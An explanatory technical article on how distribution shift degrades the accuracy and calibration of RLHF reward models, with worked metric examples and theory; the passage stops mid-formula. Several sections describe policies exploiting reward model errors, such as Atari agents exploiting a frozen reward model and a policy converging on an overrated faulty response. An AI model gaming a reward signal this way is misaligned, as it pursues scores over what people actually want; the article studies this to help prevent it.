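# How distribution shift degrades the accuracy and calibration of RLHF reward models

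## What a reward model learns, and how its inputs come to differ from its training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write what people prefer. It uses a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train the reward model on comparisons, in which a person (or, in some projects, another AI system) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model's scores then replace human judgement while the language model trains. How well this works depends on how accurate the scores are on text that differs from the text in the comparisons. A difference between training data and the data a model is used on is a distribution shift. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*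 (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes standard reward models as prone to generalising poorly to unseen inputs.

### One comparison, from label to score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a language model already fine-tuned on summaries written by Reddit users. This model, and each later version of it, is called the policy. For every post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the initial policy, the current policy and the original poster. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is at the beach the next day. His own summary mentions a first date after three years in a relationship, while the fine-tuned model's summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. If a labeller reads both and picks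 the model's summary, the post, the two summaries and the labeller's choice make up one preference pair.

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write x for the post, A for the summary the labeller picked and B for the other one. The reward model computes a score for each, r(x, A) and r(x, B), and the difference between them is the margin. The usual way to turn a margin into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption taken from the statistics of paired comparisons:

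P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −1 gives 27%. The training loss for the pair is −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 1.31 at a margin of −1, where the rejected response scores higher. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each margin is one minus the probability the model assigns to the label, so a pair with a margin of 4 (98%) has very little further influence.

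Because people disagree about such pairs, the margin can represent how many of them would choose each response. If 73 labellers in 100 would choose A, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a margin of 1, where the predicted probability is also 73%. Such disagreement is common. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three RLHF projects. But if a pair has only one label, a wider margin in favour of the chosen response always lowers the loss on that pair. Similar pairs with the opposite label then limit the model's confidence, because the same weights have to fit them too.

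In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general requests to build InstructGPT. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset. They instead processed all the pairs from each prompt together. A preference dataset can therefore contain less variety than its number of pairs suggests.

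In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a summary, the trained reward model scores the complete summary without a human labeller, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Both projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the summary's probability under the current policy and its probability under the initial one. The average of this log ratio over the current policy's summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of the reward model that draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

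The loss depends only on the margin, so adding 5 to the score of every summary of the beach post changes none of the probabilities or losses. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives the general result that the model determines scores only up to a common shift. In RLHF, this shift can differ for each prompt, because a preference pair never compares responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats comparisons as links in a graph and states that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. The relative scores of responses to different prompts therefore depend on how the network generalises.

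Developers usually fix one overall constant. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the reference summaries. This shift does not determine the constant for each prompt, so a score of 3 for a summary of the beach post and a score of 1 for a summary of another post do not show that the first summary is better. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected because it compares responses to one prompt. PPO-type reinforcement learning is largely unaffected because it subtracts an estimate of the prompt's average score before each update. A filter that discards every response below a fixed score is affected because it applies the same threshold to all prompts.

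### Changes in prompts, responses and labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a labelled pair as the product of the probability of the prompt, the probability that the policy writes each of the two responses, and the probability that the labeller prefers one response to the other. Any of these factors can change between training and use while the rest stay fixed.

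A prompt shift is a change in the distribution of prompts, such as a new topic, language or task. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested one in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by training reward models on the Reddit comparisons and evaluating them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles that the same labellers had compared. Stiennon and colleagues had already tried this transfer with their own reward models. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news pairs, and their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 62.4%. Labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%, which left the larger model little room to improve. A prompt shift is hard to isolate because changing the prompts also changes the responses. For example, models trained on the news dataset write summaries about twice as long as those of the Reddit-trained policies.

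In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different model, or from the same model after more training. Lin and colleagues took held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B. They used the instruction-tuned release and a version trained with iterative direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs in repeated rounds. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs under the original dataset's protocol, so that a change in labelling protocol could not explain a fall in accuracy.

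The labelling rule changes when different people, or people given different instructions, decide which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues measured a mild case by dividing their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on those of the held-out group. All the labellers worked on the same project, which probably kept the gap small.

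Differences in labelling instructions can create a wider gap. The same researchers prioritised helpfulness in the training labels, even for potentially harmful requests, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labellers could well rank a compliant answer and a refusal in opposite orders under the two rules. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's language models of that name, describes one reward model trained for helpfulness and another for safety. Each did best on the test set for its own criterion, but the test sets may also have differed in their prompts, so the result does not isolate the effect of the rule.

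A change in the rule for judging responses poses a different problem from new prompts or responses. If only the text is new, the original labellers would still give the right answers, and the reward model's mistakes are failures to extrapolate from their labels. But once the rule changes, even a reward model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would be wrong, and more data from them would not help.

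Tests across public datasets tend to change the prompts, responses and labellers together. Lin and colleagues describe one group of their tests as a mixture of prompt shift and response shift. Some of those tests apply a reward model trained on UltraFeedback to the Reddit and news comparisons, which also changes the labellers from GPT-4 to paid humans. A drop in accuracy on such a test could come from any of these changes.

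### Why RLHF produces its own shift

Prompt shifts and new labelling rules depend on where developers choose to use a reward model, but RLHF itself causes response shift. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between responses from supervised policies, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then starts from such a policy. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the policy's responses follow the distribution of the training pairs only at the start, and that each update moves them further from it.

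The policy moves towards responses that get high scores, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, and looked at the cases in which the improved version was also shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. Their trained policies learned to write longer summaries. Labellers may have wanted some of the added length, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, but the bias favours longer summaries whether or not the extra words help. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training distribution, "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

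Best-of-N sampling produces a weaker form of the same effect. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged but keeps only the highest-scoring of N responses. When N is 64, the retained responses resemble the small, highest-scoring fraction of the policy's output, and training pairs sampled in the ordinary way contain few such responses.

The KL penalty is partly meant to limit this shift. Stiennon and colleagues write that it keeps the policy's summaries close to those in the reward model's training data, and also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs. The penalty cannot eliminate the shift, because the policy has to change to gain anything from training. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. According to Casper and colleagues, however, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the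 new data and features it underrates disappear, so later feedback has little chance to correct the error.

Most of this analysis predates large-scale RLHF on language models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda from DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues listed the distribution of feedback as one of the approach's main challenges. They observed that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on. But a reward model also has to be accurate "off-policy", in situations the agent has never visited, to steer the agent towards untried good behaviour and away from untried bad behaviour. They considered the shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. Their evidence came from Atari games, in which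 agents trained against a frozen reward model learned to exploit it. They knew of no principled solution, but suggested two stopgaps, which were to widen the training distribution or to detect unfamiliar inputs and have a human decide what to do.

### Accuracy and calibration

In the same agenda, Leike and colleagues called for both correct scores and uncertainty estimates good enough for an agent to become cautious, or consult a person, on unfamiliar inputs. They doubted that the deep learning techniques of the time could supply such estimates. These two demands correspond to accuracy and calibration, which later studies measure.

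Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy, where confidence is the probability, between 50% and 100%, that it assigns to the response it scores higher. In a standard example from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. The model is overconfident if only 65 are right and underconfident if 95 are.

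A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, while its calibration also depends on the size of the margin between them. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the rankings, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, but it turns a margin of 0.5 into 5, which raises the implied confidence from 62% to more than 99%. Accuracy can also fall without calibration getting worse, for example if accuracy drops from 80% to 60% on unfamiliar pairs and the margins shrink to match.

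LeVine and colleagues observed something close to this second case. They tested an existing reward model on English summary comparisons, translating the prompts into French, Spanish and German and leaving the responses in English. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3%, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 14.5 to 10.8 percentage points. When they translated the responses instead, accuracy fell to 65.7% and the gap grew to 20.0 points. The test covers only one reward model and one kind of text, but it shows that a change in accuracy doesn't reliably predict the change in calibration.

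The effect of losing calibration depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so overconfidence alone doesn't change which response it picks. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten, so a developer can offset uniform overconfidence by choosing a larger β. No single value of β can offset overconfidence confined to unfamiliar responses, and training moves the policy towards those responses.

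## How accuracy and calibration are measured on preference pairs

To test a reward model, researchers need preference pairs that it did not train on. Take n such pairs, and write mᵢ for the margin of pair i, the preferred response's score minus the other's. Then

accuracy = (number of pairs with mᵢ > 0) / n

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, calls accuracy "win rate" and counts a pair with equal scores as an error. Other RLHF papers use "win rate" for how often one policy's responses beat another's.

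### Confidence and expected calibration error

LeVine and colleagues compute confidence as the larger of the two softmax values for the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model this equals the logistic function of the size of the margin:

cᵢ = σ(|mᵢ|)

This formula doesn't use the label, so researchers can compute confidence even for unlabelled pairs. Checking calibration requires many labelled pairs, because an accuracy such as 80% can only be measured over many judgements.

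The expected calibration error (ECE) makes this comparison group by group. Researchers sort the pairs into bins by confidence. For each bin b they record the number of pairs n(b), the average confidence conf(b) and the accuracy acc(b), and they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ [n(b) / n] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over all bins

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated bin lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one below it. The ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, so unlike the diagram, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

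### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a reward model is tested on 100 pairs that resemble its training data. It assigns confidence 0.6 to 40 pairs and gets 24 right, and it assigns 0.9 to the other 60 and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 69%. It is right on 60% of the first group, which matches its confidence, but on only 75% of the second, which is 0.15 below its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

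After a mild shift, the model assigns the same confidences to 100 new pairs but gets only 20 of the 40 right and 39 of the 60. Accuracy falls to 59%, the gaps grow to 0.10 and 0.25, and the ECE rises to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.19.

Now suppose the shift is extreme, and the responses are so unfamiliar that the model gives the two in each pair nearly the same score. It assigns confidence 0.52 to all 100 pairs and gets 51 right. The ECE is 0.01, the lowest of the three, although the model's accuracy is barely above chance.

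| | In distribution | Mild shift | Extreme shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 59% | 51% |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 0.662 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a reward model is useful. The confidence of 0.52 is accurate, and a developer could correctly conclude from it that these scores are unreliable, but a policy could learn almost nothing from them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, produced the same effect with trained models. They added increasing amounts of label noise to UltraFeedback, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. The ECE fell as the noise rose. Near 50% noise, where the labels contain no information, the predicted probabilities collapsed to about 0.5.

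### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong judgement at confidence 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and a correct one adds 0.01. If all pairs in a bin have the same confidence, as in the example, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = Σ [n(b) / n] × { [acc(b) − conf(b)]² + acc(b) × [1 − acc(b)] }

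The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration. The second part is large when a bin contains a near-even mix of right and wrong judgements, so it penalises a model whose confidence does not separate right judgements from wrong ones. Under the mild shift, the Brier score rises by 0.056, with half of the increase coming from each part. Under the extreme shift, the first part is close to zero and the second is 0.2499.

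A model that assigns 0.5 to every pair has a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The model under extreme shift matches this score and so has learned nothing that applies to these pairs. Under the mild shift the score is worse than 0.25, even though the model picks the better response 59% of the time, because 21 errors at confidence 0.9 raise the score more than the correct judgements lower it. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would prefer the useless model to the overconfident one. That would be a mistake for best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking counts, so the Brier score too should be reported alongside accuracy.

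Log loss is the training loss from the previous section, averaged over test pairs. A model that always assigns 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693. Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. An error has a log loss of 2.3 at confidence 0.9 and 6.9 at 0.999, while its Brier score is never more than 1. A few errors with extreme margins can therefore dominate the average log loss. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one, because a constant, uninformative predictor can look strong on ECE.

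AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In the example, it falls only from 0.58 to 0.57 under the mild shift. The model has become overconfident at both confidence levels, but it is still right more often on pairs with 0.9 confidence (65%) than on pairs with 0.6 confidence (50%), so a developer could still improve accuracy by keeping only the high-confidence pairs. LeVine and colleagues also report an AUROC, but theirs measures how well a detector separates shifted pairs from ordinary ones.

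Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that accuracy and calibration are strongly but imperfectly correlated across reward models evaluated on the same pairs. In the example, where one model is instead evaluated on different pairs, the ECE first rises and then falls while accuracy only falls.

### Rescaling the scores

Halving every score reduces a margin of 2 to 1 and lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. Accuracy doesn't change, and neither does AUROC, because the pairs keep their order of confidence, but the ECE, Brier score and log loss all change.

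In the example, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.20. Halving that margin lowers the confidence to 0.75, which equals the model's accuracy on those pairs in distribution. The confidence of the other group drops from 0.60 to 0.55, slightly below its accuracy. Overall, the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02, although the model's accuracy does not change. On the mildly shifted pairs, halving the margins lowers the ECE from 0.19 to 0.08, but the model remains overconfident on most of them. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides the margins by a constant fitted to labelled pairs.

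The best constant depends on the labellers as well as on the reward model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which trains reward models for simulated control tasks, includes the constant in the Bradley-Terry formula as a parameter for how noisily a labeller chooses. The larger the constant, the more often the labeller picks the option with the higher score. If a test set comes from less consistent labellers than the training set, the reward model will be overconfident on the test set even if its scores are as good as before.

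### Bins and the order of the two responses

LeVine and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, a standard choice for classifiers with many classes. With preference pairs, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the lower five bins stay empty and the test effectively uses only five.

A more serious error comes from the way datasets store pairs. Most calibration software expects a predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1. Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so if a researcher enters the probability that the first response is better, every label is 1 and the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, whatever the model predicts. In the 100-pair example, this gives an in-distribution ECE of 0.37 instead of 0.09, which is just one minus the average probability that the model assigns to the preferred response. As Shen and colleagues point out, a reward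 model could reach an ECE of zero this way only if it were always right and completely certain.

Their solution is to enter each pair twice, once in its original order with label 1 and once in reverse with label 0. *RewardUQ* does the same. In the example, the 60 pairs at confidence 0.9 now produce 60 entries at probability 0.9, of which 45 have label 1, and 60 mirrored entries at probability 0.1, of which 15 have label 1. The gap is 0.15 on both sides, and the ECE is again 0.09. If the bins are symmetric around 0.5, doubling the data gives the same ECE as the calculation from confidence. The diagram, however, now covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and is symmetric about its centre. Overconfidence produces a curve that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, and underconfidence produces an S-shaped curve.

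The number of pairs in each bin also affects the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 pairs at confidence 0.8, it will get 20 right on average, but chance often makes it 18 or 22. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, these deviations add up instead of canceling. The expected gap between accuracy and confidence in this bin is about 0.06, compared with about 0.006 for 2,500 pairs. A small out-of-distribution test set can therefore show a higher ECE than a large in-distribution one purely because of its size.

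Using fewer, wider bins reduces this problem but lets errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 50 pairs at confidence 0.82, of which 44 are right, and 50 at 0.88, of which 41 are right. The model is underconfident on the first set and overconfident on the second, but the bin shows no gap because its average confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 85%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* cites earlier work showing that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. Putting an equal number of pairs in each bin avoids nearly empty bins, but errors can still cancel inside them, which doesn't happen with the Brier score or log loss because they don't use bins.

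### Calibration on a mixture of inputs

Calibration errors can also cancel out across different kinds of prompts. Suppose a reward model assigns confidence 0.8 to 100 pairs about cooking and 100 pairs about tax law, and gets 90 of the cooking pairs and 70 of the tax pairs right. It is right on 80% of the 200 pairs, and no choice of bins will reveal a problem, because all the pairs have the same confidence. If the model is then used only on tax questions, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, even though its weights and the labellers have not changed.

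Thies and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts. Days with a 30% forecast of rain can include one group where it rains 20% of the time and another where it rains 40%, and the forecasts still pass the usual calibration test. They also prove that a model calibrated on full rankings of several responses is calibrated on every pair, but not the reverse. *RewardUQ* reduces cancellation by computing its measures separately for RewardBench's four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and averaging the results.

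### When labellers disagree

The examples so far have treated the label as the truth. Suppose instead that for every pair in a test set, 73% of labellers prefer response A to response B, and one randomly chosen labeller labels each pair. A reward model that always ranks A higher will match 73% of the labels. No model can match more, or achieve a Brier score below 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197.

This ceiling can be higher than the rate at which labellers agree with one another. Two random labellers in this example agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 61%, so a good reward model matches a labeller more often than a second labeller would. If independent labellers from one pool agree at rate a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. It is lowest when the labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when they split in the same proportion on every pair. The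 agreement rates of 63% and 77% that Casper and colleagues cite imply ceilings of 63–75% and 77–87%. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports results close to this range. It notes that human agreement is often below 77% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, and its larger reward model matched the human labels on 76% to 78% of the pairs.

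Disagreement has several causes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes labels that reverse the annotator's true preference, labels on ties where the interface forces an arbitrary choice, and labels that match the true preference only with some probability. If a tenth of the pairs in a test set are forced ties, even a perfect reward model will lose 5 points of accuracy. Test sets differ in how many such pairs they contain, so a reward model can score 75% on one dataset and 65% on another only because labellers found the second harder to judge. It would be wrong to treat that difference as a failure to generalise.

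Many datasets collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority label. This raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, and it also changes what a calibrated probability means. If 73% of labellers prefer A, the majority of a panel of three will prefer A 82% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five 87% of the time. A reward model that predicts 73% is then calibrated against individual labels but underconfident against majority labels. A calibrated model trained on majority labels from panels of three would predict 82%, and a developer who read that as the share of people who prefer A would overstate the consensus.

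*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions whose combined votes on a pair should match the share of annotators who prefer a response. With only three annotators, the measured share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it can't equal a true share of 73%. Even a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions therefore shows some error on the data, and the paper treats this error as irreducible for a given number of annotators per pair.

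### Other quantities called calibration

Several papers on RLHF use "calibration" to mean something else. Balashankar and colleagues define the "calibrated reward" of a response as the probability that it outscores a fresh response to the same prompt from the initial policy, with ties counted as half. They estimate it from 100 sampled responses, so a response that outscores 90 of them has a calibrated reward of 0.90. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as multiplying them all by ten, leaves this value unchanged. The calculation uses no human labels, so even a reward model that ranked every response backwards would have calibrated rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1.

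The same researchers report that reward models are typically miscalibrated, based on plots of score against rank for 100 responses to each of ten prompts from the helpfulness dataset. On most prompts the points lay well off the straight line, and the distance varied by prompt. These plots show how a reward model spaces its scores within a prompt, but they do not measure whether its judgements at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

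Calibration can also refer to single responses. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software engineering agents, treats each score as the probability that an agent's attempt at a task is good, so 70% of the attempts with a score of 0.7 should succeed. Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model can therefore have perfectly calibrated margins even if its scores can't be read as probabilities of success.

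*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% for its baseline on RewardBench, and an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9% for its best model. It groups the models' quality ratings into three tiers (bad, normal and good) and computes the ECE on those tiers. These ECEs are not comparable with the 14.5% that LeVine and colleagues measured on pairs of summaries.

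Calibration on preference pairs is most easily confused with the calibration of the chat model trained with RLHF. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to answer a question and then state their confidence from 0 to 10. They computed ECE by comparing the stated confidence with whether the answer was correct. They found that models stated high confidence more often after RLHF than before, and traced this partly to the reward models.

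To test reward models, Leng and colleagues added a prompt asking for a confidence rating and appended a line with a random rating to the responses in RewardBench. When they attached high and low ratings to two copies of the same preferred response, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a widely available reward model, scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. They then gave the preferred responses low ratings and the rejected ones high ratings, and ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 92% on the original pairs to 41%. They note that reward model training data generally lack such ratings, so the added lines are a shift in both prompts and responses. The experiment measures the reward model's accuracy, but not whether its confidence in its own judgements fell to match.

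## Theory: why a model that fits its training pairs can fail on others

A reward model can fit its training pairs as closely as its form allows and still perform poorly on other pairs, even with unlimited training data. Ackermann and colleagues derive this from a known result about covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs that leaves the labeling rule unchanged. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences. Their argument concerns the training loss, which depends on both accuracy and calibration.

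### One reward model, two policies

In an invented example, readers of the beach post like summaries of about 35 words best. Summaries of 20, 30, 40, and 50 words have true scores of 0, 1, 1, and 0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Every pair compares either 20 words with 30 (a short pair) or 40 words with 50 (a long pair). Readers prefer the longer summary 73% of the time in a short pair and 27% of the time in a long pair.

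The reward model is too simple to fit this pattern. Its score is a constant θ times the number of words divided by ten. The longer summary always has ten more words, so the margin in its favour is always θ, and the model predicts that readers prefer it with probability σ(θ). The training loss is lowest when σ(θ) equals the share of labels that favour the longer summary. If the initial policy produces 95% short pairs and 5% long ones, this share is 71% and the best θ is 0.89.

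Because θ is positive, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards longer summaries. Once the policy produces 10% short pairs and 90% long ones, readers favour the longer summary in only 32% of pairs, and the best θ is −0.78. The trained reward model still uses 0.89, so its confidence stays at 71% while its accuracy drops from 71% to 32%. Its log loss on the new pairs is 0.95, compared with 0.62 for the best θ and 0.69 for predicting 50% on every pair. Training on more pairs from the initial policy would only make the model's estimate of the 71% more precise.

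The general argument has the same structure. Write L₁(θ) for the expected loss on pairs from the initial policy and Lₜ(θ) for the expected loss on pairs from the policy at a later step t. Let θ₁ be the parameters that minimise L₁, and θₜ those that minimise Lₜ. By the definition of a minimum,

Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ)

The two sides are equal at the start of reinforcement learning, when the policies coincide. Afterwards they generally differ, because a misspecified model cannot fit every pair well, and the best overall fit depends on which pairs are common. Training on more pairs from the initial policy converges to θ₁, so it does not close the gap. The policy's updates use the reward model's scores, so the error carries over to them. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning.

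The inequality does not imply that accuracy falls. If θ₁ were 0.9 and θₜ were 0.4, both models would rank every pair identically, and only calibration would get worse. The inequality also does not imply that a fixed reward model's loss rises as the policy trains. The paper bounds the excess loss by a sum of two terms and states that both are positive, but only the sum has to be non-negative. One term is the change in the fixed model's loss from the first policy's pairs to the later policy's, which is negative if the later pairs are easier to judge.

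In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts while penalising large policy gradients. With a strong penalty, the reward model's loss on pairs from the current policy fell below its value at the start of training.

### If the class contains the true preferences

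Now let the reward model fit a quadratic curve to the word count. The curve −(words − 20)(words − 50)/200 reproduces all four true scores, so the class contains the truth. In the 2026 study, Ackermann and colleagues write the excess loss of a reward model over the true reward as an average over pairs:

L(model) − L(truth) = average of KL(p, q)

Here p is the true probability that a reader prefers one response, q is the model's prediction, and KL is the divergence between the two. Each term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, a curve that minimises the loss on the initial policy's pairs must therefore match p on both short and long pairs, so it also minimises the loss after any shift in the mixture of the two.

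This requires the initial policy to produce, at least occasionally, every response that the later policy produces. Language models formally meet this requirement because they assign every possible text a positive probability, but a finite dataset may still contain no useful examples. If one in 1,000 of the initial policy's responses is of a certain kind, both responses in a pair are of that kind once in a million pairs. A dataset of 278,496 pairs, the size Ackermann and colleagues use, contains 0.28 such pairs on average. If the later policy writes mostly responses of this kind, the reward model can only extrapolate.

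Training can also fail with unlimited data when the labels come from a different process than the loss assumes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside RLHF in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They trained a language model to predict which of 12 events would follow a simulated robot push. They then continued training with a Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons where a judge picked the one of two candidate events that was closer to what had happened. An event that never happens can win such a comparison if the other candidate is even further from what happened.

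This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto events that occurred in no simulated version of the situation. Raising the number of comparisons per situation from 16 to 1,024 did not remove the error. The optimum of the loss, which the researchers had computed before training, placed 37.9 points on such events. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule avoided the error. The optimum depends in principle on which pairs the judge sees, but it misplaced almost the same amount (37.8 to 39.1 points) under five ways of choosing them. In this task, the wrong assumption about the labels mattered far more than the distribution of pairs.

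### Low average error and high regret

Under distribution shift, a reward model with a small average training error can still produce a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best policy would. Ackermann and colleagues cite a proof of this by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

Suppose almost every response to a prompt has a true score of 5, and the reward model scores these responses correctly. One faulty response has a true score of 0, but the reward model gives it 10. If the initial policy writes the faulty response once in 10,000 attempts, the reward model's average error is only 0.001, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain the faulty response with a probability of about 18%. Yet a policy that maximises the reward model's score writes only the faulty response, so its regret is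 5. If the initial policy wrote the faulty response even more rarely, the average error would be smaller, but the regret would still be 5.

A low enough average error guarantees low regret if no response is too rare. If the initial policy writes every response with probability at least p, an average error of ε means that the error on any single response is at most ε/p, and the regret of a score-maximising policy is at most 2ε/p. For texts of dozens of words, p is so small that the guarantee has no practical value.

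A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With penalty coefficient β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(score/β). In the example, the faulty response has a probability of 1.5% when β is 1 and 69% when β is 0.5. With the same reward model, the regret rises from 0.07 to 3.4.

### Importance weighting and its cost

One way to correct for covariate shift is to collect labels on the current policy's responses. Importance weighting instead reuses the old labels and gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. Write π₁ for the initial policy, πₜ for the current one, and A and B for the two responses to prompt x. The weight of a pair is

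w = [πₜ(A | x) × πₜ(B | x)] / [π₁(A | x) × π₁(B | x)]

The prompt and label probabilities cancel because neither has changed. The average weighted loss over the initial policy's pairs then equals, in expectation, the loss on the current policy's pairs. In the summary example, short pairs get a weight of 10/95, or 0.11, and long pairs get 90/5, or 18. The weighted share of labels favouring the longer summary is 32%, and training gives θ = −0.78 without any new labels. However, the developer must know the initial policy's probability for every response in the dataset, so this method can't use preference data from unknown sources.

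Ackermann and colleagues bound the error of a reward model trained this way on N pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W × R + W × C × √[(2/N) × ln(2/δ)]

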